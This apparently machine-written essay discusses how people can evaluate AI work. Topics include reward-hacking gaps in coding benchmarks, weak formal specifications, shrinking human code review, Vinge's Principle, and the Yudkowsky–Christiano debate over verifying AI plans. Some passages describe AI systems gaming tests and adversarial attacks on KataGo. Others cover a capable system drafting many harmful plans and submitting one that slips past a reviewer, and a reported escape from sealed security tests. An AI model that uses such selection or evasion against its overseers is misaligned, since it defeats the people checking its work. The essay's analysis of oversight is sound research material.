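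Zhao and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap", after the term for scoring well on a measure without achieving its purpose. The name is somewhat misleading, because Δ also counts ordinary mistakes, as they acknowledge for the database. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero, so a zero gap doesn't prove quality. The comparison still shows how little an evaluator can learn from the visible score alone. Adding visible tests of combined features cut the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task.

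They also tested a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. Its developers had worked with a well-known suite of more than 900 test programs, and the compiler passed them all. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, even though about half of the hidden tests came from that same suite. Nearly all the failures occurred because the compiler accepted invalid programs. For instance, it reported no error when a program gave three numbers to a function that took two. The suite contained only valid programs, so no one could have noticed this problem from its results.

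An earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix to the SpecBench paper, shows how testing code by itself can miss how it will perform within a larger program. Agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips and could see how fast each one ran by itself. The researchers then put the programs into complete jobs that train a neural network. In 73.8% of cases, the small program ran faster but the complete job either ran no faster or failed.

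### Static analysis, proof and specifications

Static analysis means drawing conclusions about a program without running it. Unlike a test, a sound analysis covers every input. One common method tracks the range in which each variable must lie. Suppose a program sets x to the remainder when a positive whole number is divided by 5, and then sets y to x − x. The analyser computes that x lies between 0 and 4. If it calculates y from that range alone, it finds that y lies between −4 (0 − 4) and 4 (4 − 0). This is correct but too wide to be helpful, because y is always 0. If the next line uses y as a position in a list, the analyser will warn about negative positions that can never occur. Covering every input means accepting some false alarms like this. Many everyday tools miss some errors in exchange for fewer false alarms, so an evaluator can't treat a lack of warnings as proof that a program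 has no errors.

A formal proof can establish much more detailed claims that also hold for every input. It shows that a program meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program should do. But somebody has to write the specification, and it may not match what the user wanted. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) made this point in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, a well-known attack on program verification. People start with an informal idea of what they need, and a program is formal, so someone must at some stage turn the informal idea into something formal, and that step can't itself be formal. They also argued that real specifications are long and odd. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, involved more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for going uphill and another for going downhill.

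De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and returns to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". The programmer now knows that the code is logically correct, but not how reliable or safe it is, or what happens outside its working limits. They worried that such a message would encourage people to remove safeguards.

They wrongly predicted that no verifier would ever pass a real-life program of any size. Researchers have since produced machine-checked proofs for an operating-system kernel, seL4, and a C compiler, CompCert. The paper's point about specifications doesn't depend on that prediction, because a proof of any length still leaves open whether the specification matches what people need. *Letter to the Editor*, a reply in the same journal, called the paper's observations excellent but made an objection that also holds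 up well: the paper presented the debate as a choice between sensible engineers who ignore verification and naive enthusiasts who expect too much of it.

Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026), in *VeriEquivBench*, give a simple example of how a specification can go wrong. A program should return the larger of two numbers, a and b. The specification requires only that

result ≥ a.

A correct program meets this requirement, but so does one that always returns a, even when b is larger, and a verifier would rightly pass both. Similarly, a program that searches a list should return the position of an item, or −1 if the item isn't there. If the specification only requires the answer to be −1 or a valid position, a program that always returns −1 passes without searching the list.

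Even experts often make such mistakes. Zeng and colleagues cite an analysis of DafnySynthesis, a collection of small programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in automatic verifier. The analysis found that 10% of the expert-written specifications were wrong, and Zeng and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in another 18%.

To catch weak specifications, they check the implication in both directions. The verifier first confirms that the code meets the specification. It then takes an arbitrary result that the specification allows and tries to prove that the code would return the same one. The faulty specification above allows 4 when a is 3 and b is 5, but the code returns 5. The proof therefore fails, which shows that the specification is too weak.

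This check can't show that the specification is what the user wanted. A model that misunderstands a request can write the wrong program and a specification that describes it exactly. De Millo and colleagues had already warned that comparing a program with its specification is only worthwhile if people derive the two independently, and they aren't independent when one AI system writes both. Zeng and colleagues therefore also have a model translate the specification back into ordinary language for the user to confirm. In their experiments, a language model took the user's place as judge.

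Their results also show a practical reason to use weak specifications. The benchmark has 2,389 problems, most of them adapted from a programming-practice site. They had a model write detailed specifications for these problems, but code with those specifications generally failed the verifier, so they added versions with incomplete specifications that passed. The best model they tested, Claude 4 Sonnet, solved 75.81% of an older set of simple problems and none of the new ones in four attempts. That model dates from 2025, so its score is little guide to current systems, but a developer who accepts whatever passes the verifier still has a reason to choose weaker specifications.

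### When people review the code

Someone with time to read the code can notice that a specification is too weak or that a compiler has no parser. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to code review at a software company that set out to double its engineers' productivity with AI. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer chose the number of merged pull requests per engineer as the measure of productivity. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

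Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Not all of this was due to AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools with that of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is that the tools multiplied output by 1.46. Even this figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

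The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with at least one written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI tools rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, 11 of which had no human review, there were later 310, about 99 of which had none. The number with a human comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, so people did more careful reviewing in total even as the amount of code that no person reviewed grew.

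Other studies find a less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations and found that people reviewed pull requests with traces of AI use less often than other pull requests, with a median difference of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removed the difference, which suggests that it has more to do with who submits the code than with AI use. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five coding agents attracted more comments on average than those from humans. A study by He and colleagues also found about 9% more human comments on AI-written requests than on comparable ones by the same developer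 in the same month, so the thinner review at their company came from the growth in volume rather than from reviewers paying less attention to AI code.

All these studies count reviews and comments. They don't show how many faults reviewers would find, because nobody planted known faults in the code and checked which ones people caught. The number of comments also doesn't show how closely the code was checked, since a long discussion may be about variable names, and a reviewer may read carefully for an hour and then approve the code without commenting.

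The company did have some evidence of what happened after the code went into use. Despite the thinner review, the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier one, usually because something broke) stayed flat or fell slightly. The share that got merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. They point out, though, that the merge rate is weak evidence of quality once the review that controls merging has become more lenient.

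A flat revert rate is good evidence against a sudden flood of code that visibly fails, because people would have had to undo it. It is much weaker evidence that the code is as good as before. Let d be the share of changes with a serious fault, and q the probability that someone notices such a fault and reverts the change during the study. Ignoring reverts made for other reasons, the revert rate is

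d × q.

A 2% revert rate could mean that 4% of changes are faulty and people revert half of those, or that 8% are faulty and people revert a quarter. Less human review could plausibly lead to the second case, because people who never read a piece of code are less likely to connect a later problem with it. Some faults also take longer to appear than the study lasted, such as an unexploited security hole or code that becomes hard to change.

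Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. He and colleagues estimate that bug-fix requests per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all requests. They can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired new AI-written code or old problems that developers now had time to fix. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. This is mildly reassuring, but the data didn't show whether a fix touched the same files as the AI-written change.

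Even if d and q stayed constant, tripling the number of changes would triple the number of faults that enter the company's software. Customers are affected by the number of faults, not the share of changes that contain them. To find out whether q had fallen, a company could put a few known, harmless faults into its review queue and count how many of them human reviewers report.

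## Predicting the result without predicting the moves

A person may be unable to predict what a system will do next but confident of the result, which is the opposite of a code reviewer's position. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives an example in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). A friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the friend will turn at each junction, but he is sure they will arrive, and he would be just as sure if they had started from another part of the city. He only has to believe that the friend wants him to catch his flight, knows the streets and can plan a route.

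In the notation used so far, the friend's turns are y and the layout of the streets is s. The passenger doesn't know s, but the friend does and chooses y to suit it:

P(arrive) = Σ_s P(s) Σ_y P(y | s) P(arrive | y, s).

Suppose a route has ten junctions, each with two exits, only one of which leads towards the airport. If the passenger has no idea which is which, every sequence of turns has a probability of 1 in 1,024. The friend takes the right sequence whatever the layout, so P(arrive) is still close to 1. Beforehand, the passenger would give the same probabilities to the turns of a driver who tossed a coin at each junction. But that driver's turns don't depend on s, so they would arrive on only one trip in 1,024, assuming no second chances.

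A reader objects in a comment under the essay that this isn't strange, because a thermostat does the same. If you set one to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. This kind of prediction requires a system that adjusts what it does until it gets a particular result, but the reader is right that the system doesn't have to be intelligent.

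### Vinge's Principle

In chess, unlike in the strange city, everyone can see the whole position. Yet amateurs can't reliably predict a strong program's moves, and Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains why. If you always knew where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, would move, you could play at least as well by making those moves yourself. So in any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. The principle is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a superhuman intelligence. An editor replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." According to Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, the version for fiction, characters can't be significantly smarter than their authors.

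The principle doesn't rule out predicting most of the moves. An amateur can often see that a program has to recapture a piece. But someone who could predict 38 of Deep Blue's 40 moves might still play much worse than Deep Blue if the other two decided the game.

Deep Blue's programmers gave up the ability to foresee its moves when they built it to play chess better than they did. They still knew that it would choose moves that led towards winning. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes this state of mind, in which an observer of a sufficiently intelligent program becomes less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the final outcome.

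A prediction of the result can still be wrong, even if it deserves more confidence than a prediction of the moves. Arbital dates Deep Blue's victory over the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to 1996, but according to *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026), Kasparov won that year's match 4–2 and lost the 1997 rematch 3.5–2.5. Anyone who predicted that Deep Blue would win in 1996 was right about what it was built to do but overestimated how well it would do it.

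### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

A belief about who will win a chess game is more than the sum of one's beliefs about the moves, as Arbital shows with a thought experiment. In it, you play Deep Blue and write down a probability for every legal move before each of its turns. These probabilities can be well calibrated (events that you give 5% happen 5% of the time) even if you know very little chess. For example, if there are 20 legal moves, you can give each of them 5%, and exactly one of the 20 will happen.

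Now suppose a second player, RandomBlue, replaces Deep Blue. It picks each move at random, using the probabilities you would have assigned to Deep Blue's moves in that position. Your prediction for the next move is therefore the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

Suppose you give Deep Blue's actual move a probability of 0.2 each time. If RandomBlue faced the same 40 positions, the chance that it would choose the same move in all of them is

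0.2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻²⁸.

A better guesser would still be very unlikely to predict every move. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) tested the reverse problem of programs predicting human players' moves. Ordinary chess engines matched at most 46% of the moves, and Maia, a program trained for the purpose, matched just over 52%. At 52% per move, the chance of matching 40 in a row is about 4 × 10⁻¹².

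RandomBlue doesn't have to copy Deep Blue to win, though, because other moves may be just as good. Its chance of winning depends on how often it makes a serious mistake. If you assign a 5% probability each turn to moves that would lose the game, RandomBlue has only a 13% chance of avoiding them all for 40 moves. How well it plays therefore depends on your probabilities. If you are a beginner who treats all legal moves as equally likely, it plays at random, but a grandmaster's probabilities would make it a much stronger opponent.

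You could object that Deep Blue almost never blunders, so you should give blunders almost no probability, and then RandomBlue wouldn't make them either. That works for moves that you can recognise as blunders. The trouble comes from moves that you can't judge. Imagine 1,000 positions in which Deep Blue could give up its queen for no obvious return. They all look alike to you. You believe that the sacrifice wins in 20 of them and loses in the other 980, but you can't calculate far enough ahead to tell which are which. Deep Blue can usually tell. Say it plays the sacrifice 90% of the time when it works and 0.1% of the time when it doesn't. The probability that you should write down is then the same in every position:

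0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.019.

Each player will sacrifice its queen in about 19 of the 1,000 positions. About 18 of Deep Blue's 19 sacrifices will work. RandomBlue chooses at random, regardless of whether the sacrifice works, so on average fewer than one of its 19 will work.

The same unexpected move is therefore bad news about one opponent and good news about the other. When Deep Blue gives up its queen, the probability that the sacrifice works jumps from 2% to

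0.018 / 0.01898 ≈ 95%,

so you should expect to lose. When RandomBlue does it, the probability stays at 2%, and you are probably a queen ahead. Arbital explains the first case by what the choice reveals about Deep Blue's search. If Deep Blue picks an unlikely-looking move, its search has scored that move above every alternative, including the one you thought best. Your favourite may be worse than it looked. But the surprising move also had to beat all the others, so it is probably much better than you realised.

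Your two expectations can differ only because your ability to calculate is limited. Someone who could follow every line of play to its end would know which 20 sacrifices work, and would assign a probability of 0.9 to those and 0.001 to the rest. A RandomBlue that used these probabilities would handle the sacrifices as well as Deep Blue. A logically omniscient reasoner is one who knows everything that follows from what they know. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, makes the general point that for such a reasoner, believing that an agent will act rationally amounts to knowing exactly what it will do.

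Another comment on Yudkowsky's essay contrasts Kasparov with a simplified pinball machine, in which a ball falls left or right at each of several points. If you have the probabilities for every point, you can calculate where the ball will end up. But probabilities for each of Kasparov's moves aren't enough to predict the result of his game, because you also have to know that he is trying to win.

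### How competence can mislead

In the queen example, the conclusion depends on Deep Blue rarely playing a sacrifice that fails. If it did so 2% of the time instead of 0.1%, seeing it sacrifice the queen would raise the probability that the sacrifice works to only about 48%. A program can be superhuman in ordinary games and still make bad mistakes in certain positions.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found such a weakness in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. They trained opponents only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Their best opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, by luring KataGo into leaving a large ring of its own stones open to capture. Even amateurs could beat this opponent, and human experts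 who learned its method could beat KataGo without a computer. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of the games when it examined ten million positions a move.

KataGo's developer later added positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new opponent trained against the updated program still won 56% of its games, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

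A spectator who knew only that KataGo was superhuman would have predicted the wrong winner in most of these games. They would also have mistaken its surprising blunders for brilliant moves. KataGo had earned its reputation against opponents trying to play good Go, so the reputation was much weaker evidence of how it would do against an opponent trained to find its mistakes.

Some researchers want to base trust in a more capable agent on its design as well as its record. According to Vinge's Principle, anyone who approves the design of such an agent has to do so without knowing its exact future actions. Arbital calls reasoning under this constraint Vingean reflection. *Embedded Agency* reported in 2019 that formal results covered only limited kinds of decision procedure, such as those that aim for a good-enough result. It also describes the procrastination paradox, in which an agent that trusts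 its future self without good reason can put off a task forever because it always expects to do the task later.

### When the aim is unknown

Deep Blue's programmers knew its aim because they had written the program's scoring rules. Suppose a spectator doesn't know whether a program is playing to win or playing a variant in which the aim is to lose. Let a be the probability that it aims to win, and c the probability that it gets the result it aims for. Ignoring draws,

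P(win) = a × c + (1 − a)(1 − c).

Greater competence makes a win more likely only if the program's aim is probably the one you want. If a = 0.5, the probability of a win is 0.5 whatever the value of c, so learning that the program is very good at its game doesn't help the spectator predict who will win. If a = 0.1, raising c from 0.6 to 0.99 reduces the probability of a win from 0.42 to about 0.11.

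An observer can learn something about a competent system without knowing its aim. In another of Arbital's examples, people find a giant alien machine. From its metal pipes and superconducting cables, they could infer that someone very capable designed it and that it moves energy efficiently. Many different aims require energy, so the guess about energy is reasonable even if they don't know the machine's purpose. But they still wouldn't know whether they would like the result of switching it on.

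Observers could also try to infer a machine's aim from what it has done before. Arbital suggests that if one short description fits the results of an agent's past actions, that kind of result may be the agent's goal, and similar results are likely in future. But more than one goal can fit the same record. If a navigation program's routes have always been both the quickest and the cheapest, nobody can tell whether it is choosing for speed or price until a toll makes the quickest route more expensive than a slower one.

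Predictions about very advanced AI sometimes rest on an unstated assumption about its aims. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that we can't anticipate the strategies of an AI system that repeatedly improves itself, except that they would use every capability for misuse at once. The first claim is close to Vinge's Principle, but the second requires an assumption about what the system is trying to do, because a very capable system could also do harmless work very well.

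### The chessboard and the wider world

Predicting that Deep Blue will win is also easier because chess has a definite end, and its rules determine who has won. Even in a board game, though, the scoring rules can make a prediction wrong. Wang and colleagues' first opponent played a version of KataGo that didn't search ahead, and won by tricking it into passing too early. The game then ended, and a scoring system for computer Go gave KataGo no points for a large area because a few enemy stones were still there. People playing each other would normally agree that such stones were lost and remove them, so a spectator could have judged the position correctly by human custom and still been wrong about who would win. Many real tasks have no scoring rule, so two people who ask a system to improve a school may disagree about whether it has succeeded.

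The wider world also allows many more kinds of action. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. A novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. People can contain even a perfect noughts and crosses player, because they can play perfectly too and force a draw.

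This holds only while the program can't act outside the game. Yudkowsky imagines a noughts-and-crosses program that turns its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. The example is deliberately far-fetched, but Anthropic's supposedly sealed security tests failed in a similar way.

A program that is less intelligent than people overall can still be uncontainable, because it may search among options they tend to overlook and so surprise them. In the strong form of uncontainability, the agent uses facts people don't know, so they wouldn't recognise its plan as good even if they saw it. Yudkowsky compares this to showing someone from the eleventh century a sketch of an air conditioner without explaining how it works or showing them one running.

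When an agent can act outside a closed game, knowing that it will reach its goal is only part of knowing the consequence. The airport passenger predicted one feature of o, that the car would arrive, but the value U(o) also depends on whether the driver ran a red light or hit a cyclist on the way. A spectator could ignore such side effects with Deep Blue because Deep Blue could only choose moves in a game.

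### How much unpredictability rules out

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same ideas. He argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, they could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. He concludes that unpredictability will forever make "100% safe AI an impossibility", although people can still make AI safer.

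The proof is essentially Vinge's argument, and it rules out only perfect prediction by a person without a machine's help. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance, and that people can often predict an overall outcome without knowing the steps. He compares this to predicting a physical process without following each atom. He also quotes people who think much about a superintelligence would be predictable. For example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that its creators' values would be a good guide to what the world will look like afterwards, and the physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that the laws of physics rule some things out.

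Unpredictable actions make complete safety impossible only if safety always depends on which specific actions a system takes, and sometimes it doesn't. A novice who can't predict any of a chess program's moves can still be sure that it won't knock over the board if the program has no way to touch the board. Far fewer guarantees like this exist for an agent with broad access to the internet, and Yampolskiy's worry is more serious there. But nobody can promise 100% safety for a bridge or a medicine either, so it is more useful to ask which results people can predict well enough to act on.

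Yampolskiy also proposes, as a rule of thumb, that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the system. RandomBlue is a counterexample, because you expect its moves to surprise you exactly as much as Deep Blue's, yet you expect to beat it.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes predicting measurable results, such as success or safety, instead of a system's full behaviour. In one example, a company asks a language model for a marketing speech. The company wants original wording, so it doesn't want to predict the text, but it does want to know whether the speech will be offensive and whether people will buy the product.

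The paper also describes six hypothetical systems for driving cars, each with an average performance of 62.5%. For one of them, performance depends almost entirely on how winding the road is. For two others, there may be no simple pattern. The owner of the first car can look at a map and stay at home when the road is too winding, but the owners of the other two have little basis for predicting how well their cars will drive. The paper argues that, other things being equal, the more predictable system is better. Such predictions depend on records of similar trips, so they are least reliable for a kind of trip nobody has tried.

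### Working out the moves by hand

A reader commenting on Arbital's entry objects to Vinge's Principle. The reader argues that a person could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by doing all of its program's calculations on paper, so perhaps Deep Blue is only faster than people, not better at chess.

Arbital's statement of the principle allows for this because it concerns prediction "without machine aid". Doing the calculation by hand would be as hopeless as it is for a language model, and anyone who finished would know the move without having become better at chess.

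Even if they somehow had Deep Blue's reply to every possible position, they still wouldn't know who was going to win. The result against Kasparov would also depend on his moves, which aren't part of Deep Blue's program. In principle, they could use the list of replies to work out whether any opponent could beat Deep Blue. But if the opponent had 30 options at each of 40 turns, they would have to follow 30⁴⁰, or about 10⁵⁹, possible games. If the opponent were another program whose moves they could also compute, they could learn the result by playing the whole game through in advance.

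Someone can therefore know every reply that Deep Blue would make without knowing whether it will beat Kasparov, and a spectator who can't predict a single move may be nearly certain that it will beat an amateur. This is true even though everyone can see the whole board.

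## Can people check a plan they could not have made?

Someone who asks an AI system for a plan has to decide whether to carry it out before they see the result. Judging a plan may be much easier than making one. Most people couldn't build a kettle, but they can tell whether one boils water. If AI outputs are like kettles in this way, people can use the ideas of systems far more capable than themselves and reject the bad ones.

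Yudkowsky argues that this won't work for the plans that matter most. He gives his reasons in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay on the website of MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most kinds of mental work at least as well as people.)

### Plans that use facts people don't have

Yudkowsky is thinking of an AI system that is smarter than people in the field where they use it. They ask it for a "pivotal act", his term for something big enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

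- An output takes effect through the real world, which is huge and which people know only in part.
- If people can't already carry out the act, a plan for it will use facts that the AI has worked out and they haven't.
- To approve a plan safely by reading it, people must be able to foresee its results from their own knowledge.
- Therefore, people can't safely approve such a plan by reading it.

Yudkowsky doesn't spell out the premise about foreseeing the results, but his conclusion depends on it.

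Suppose a system proposes to raise wheat yields by spreading a certain fungus, and the plan depends on how the fungus behaves in cold soil. The system has worked this out and puts the chance of success at 90%. The evaluator sees only a 10% chance that the fungus behaves as the plan requires, and a 5% chance of success if it doesn't. Their own estimate is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135.

The evaluator could raise this figure because a capable system chose the plan, as a spectator does when Deep Blue gives up its queen. But the spectator knows that Deep Blue is trying to win, while the evaluator is reading the plan because they aren't sure what the system is trying to do.

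In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky returns to his air conditioner example, this time with readers in the thirteenth century. Even a drawing correct in every detail wouldn't show them why the air comes out cold. A pump squeezes a gas until it is hot, and the gas then loses heat through a pipe outside the room and turns to liquid. The liquid passes through a narrow valve into a pipe inside the room, where the pressure is low, so it boils and takes in heat from the air. A medieval metalworker who could trace every pipe in the drawing still couldn't work out what the machine would do, because they wouldn't know that a liquid boils at a lower temperature when the pressure drops.

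Yudkowsky applies the example mainly to persuasion. People understand their own minds poorly, so they might read a strategy for manipulating them and still not see why it would work.

An explanation would help the metalworker, who already knows that wet skin feels cold in the wind. The metalworker could also switch the machine on. But people can understand why a design works without knowing everything it will do. Around 1930, manufacturers began to fill refrigerators with chlorofluorocarbons, and they later used them in air conditioners. These gases seemed safe because they don't burn and are not very poisonous. Engineers knew why the machines produced cold air, but more than forty years passed before chemists worked out, in 1974, that the gases could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere.

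Yudkowsky writes that he would accept a powerful AI that did its job with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, so he isn't asking for perfect foresight. He also thinks people could solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. But he worries that they wouldn't get to try again after the first serious mistake with a system this powerful.

### Whether a useful plan needs unknown facts

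Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, disputes the premise that a plan worth asking for must use facts people lack. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He thinks AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as alignment research or convincing demonstrations of the risk, none of which has to be decisive.

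Christiano also expects AI systems to transform the world through their speed and low cost, well before they need to understand much of it better than people do. A system that did ten years of ordinary laboratory work in a month would be very valuable, even if a chemist could follow every step. He originally added that such systems would make human work on alignment obsolete while they were still worse than people in many ways. He withdrew this claim after a reader questioned it, but still thought the systems' contribution to alignment might be large.

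This objection limits Yudkowsky's argument but doesn't remove the difficulty, because ten years of laboratory work done in a month still produces ten years of reports for someone to read. At the software company that tripled its code changes, reviewers couldn't keep up, even though they could have understood most of the code. In mathematics, AI systems already claim results that experts had looked for and not found.

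### The dispute over everyday experience

Christiano's main objection is to the premise about foreseeing results. He thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong that people couldn't verify an AI system's proposals, and certainly too confident about it. In research and development, Christiano writes, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". As everyday examples, he has noted elsewhere that reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, that investigators often catch a fraud with a small fraction of the effort that went into it, and that people can tell software is useful without being able to write it.

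John Wentworth, who also works on alignment, replies that people get this impression from a biased sample. They tend to hand over work that is easy to check, because it is easier to buy and sell. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy to check, and that people delegate 90% of those but only 10% of the rest. Then

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90%

of the work they have delegated was easy to check, and their experience will suggest that nearly all work is.

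Wentworth adds that even familiar products have properties that buyers find hard to judge. He has often sat at a desk, got a sore neck and only later realised that the screen was at a bad angle. Anyone can check in a second that a chair holds their weight, but a badly arranged desk may feel fine for hours. He also points out that reviewing a paper is easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. If missing an error carried the death penalty, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answers that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either. He argues that a reasonable chance of catching a fault is enough to make delegation worthwhile.

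Wentworth's clearest counterexample is the halting problem, where producing a program that halts is easy but checking whether a program halts is impossible in general. Christiano replies that a checker doesn't have to judge every case. If he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and someone brings one that is 6.000001 inches tall, he would need a very precise instrument to check it, but he can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, despite Rice's theorem, a customer can keep asking for a simpler program.

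This works if the checker knows that they are unsure. Wentworth's worry is an output that looks clear and isn't, because something has selected it to look that way. Suppose that a reviewer would pass one harmful plan in 1,000, and that their verdicts on different plans are independent. A harmful plan that a system picks at random has a 0.1% chance of getting through. But if the system drafts 5,000 harmful plans and can predict the reviewer's verdicts, the chance that at least one of them would pass is

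1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%,

and it can submit that one. The reviewer has become no less careful, but a 0.1% error rate no longer protects them.

Christiano also answers that people can easily confirm a flaw once someone points it out. He asked for an example of a software security hole where this is hard. He cites the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write code that looks innocent but secretly does something else. He found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once they knew where to look. If people still disagreed about a security hole, someone could settle the matter by using it to break in.

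Wentworth answers that people wouldn't know about flaws they couldn't recognise, so the lack of examples shows very little. He cites juries as indirect evidence because he considers them notoriously unreliable. He infers that ordinary people can't always tell when one lawyer has exposed a real hole in the other's case.

Christiano doesn't think the question is very hard to study. Researchers can look for flaws that take an expert an hour to notice, then for ones that take ten hours or a hundred. In fields where a demonstration can settle the matter, they can also ask skilled people to try to create such flaws. He seems right about flaws that somebody eventually finds. If the number of flaws falls steeply as the hours increase, probably few would take a thousand hours to notice. But the trend comes from people's work, and it might not hold for a system that knows more than any of the experts.

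### What the mathematics supports

The belief that checking is easier than producing also has a source in computer science, where researchers sort problems by how much computation they need. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. More exactly, there must be a checking program V such that, for every input x,

the answer is yes ⇔ there is a w such that V(x, w) = 1.

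Here w is the proof. Its length and the time V takes can grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of x.

For example, the numbers 14, 9, 7, 6, 4 and 2 can be divided into two groups with the same total, because 14 and 7 add up to 21 and so do the other four. With 100 numbers there are 2⁹⁹ ways to divide them, or about 6 × 10²⁹, but checking a proposed division takes only about a hundred additions. When the numbers have many digits, nobody knows a method that always finds an equal division quickly.

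The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly. Most researchers believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems with easily checked answers are hard to solve. But as Wentworth points out, NP is defined to include only problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check. We therefore can't infer from the conjecture how many of the tasks that people give to AI systems have an easily checked answer. Choosing a school for a child doesn't have one, because nobody has written down a test that the right choice must pass.

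Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed in October to have disproved the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis is a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, and implies that the time needed to solve certain problems in NP grows exponentially with their size. If the disproof is right, some searches can be done faster than most researchers had assumed, but P and NP could still be different.

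Producing an object of some kind is sometimes easier than recognising one. A person can multiply the primes 89 and 97 in half a minute to get 8,633. Someone who sees only 8,633 and wants to know whether it is the product of two primes may have to try dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and so on up to 89, the twenty-fourth prime. If the primes have 300 digits each, a computer can multiply them in far less than a second, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them from the product. Checking is easy if the producer reveals the two factors, because a computer can quickly confirm that both are prime and that they multiply to give the number.

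Revealing the factors doesn't answer every question about the number. Some encryption systems use such a product as a public key, and anyone who knows the factors can read the messages. A customer who buys a key can check that the supplied factors are correct, but no test on the number will show whether the supplier kept a copy of them, because that depends on what the supplier did.

A checker who wants to know whether a plan is safe is usually asking whether it has no serious flaw. Let C(y, t) = 1 if plan y causes serious harm in situation t, and 0 otherwise. The two possible claims about y are:

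- a flaw exists: C(y, t) = 1 for some t;
- no flaw exists: C(y, t) = 0 for every t.

Showing that a plan has a flaw takes only one situation, which anyone can check if C is easy to compute, but showing that it has no flaw means covering every situation. A shortcut can sometimes do this. For instance, if a program runs without permission to delete files, nobody needs to test every input to know that it won't delete any. But most researchers believe that a short proof doesn't always exist. If it did, NP would equal co-NP, the class of problems in which every "no" has a short proof. For real plans, C is also hard to compute, because working out what happens in even one situation may require facts that nobody has.

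This asymmetry helps to explain why fraud is often easy to catch and sabotage may not be. Suppose that a reviewer has time to examine 100 of a plan's 1,000 steps, and would notice a false entry in any step they examine. A fraud that needs 50 false entries in different places has less than a 1% chance of escaping, because

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005.

A saboteur who needs only one bad step has a 90% chance of escaping detection. Christiano says the reviewer can confirm the bad step at once if a second person points it out. But somebody has to find it, so researchers train AI systems to act as critics.

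### A smarter judge who still cannot score the answer

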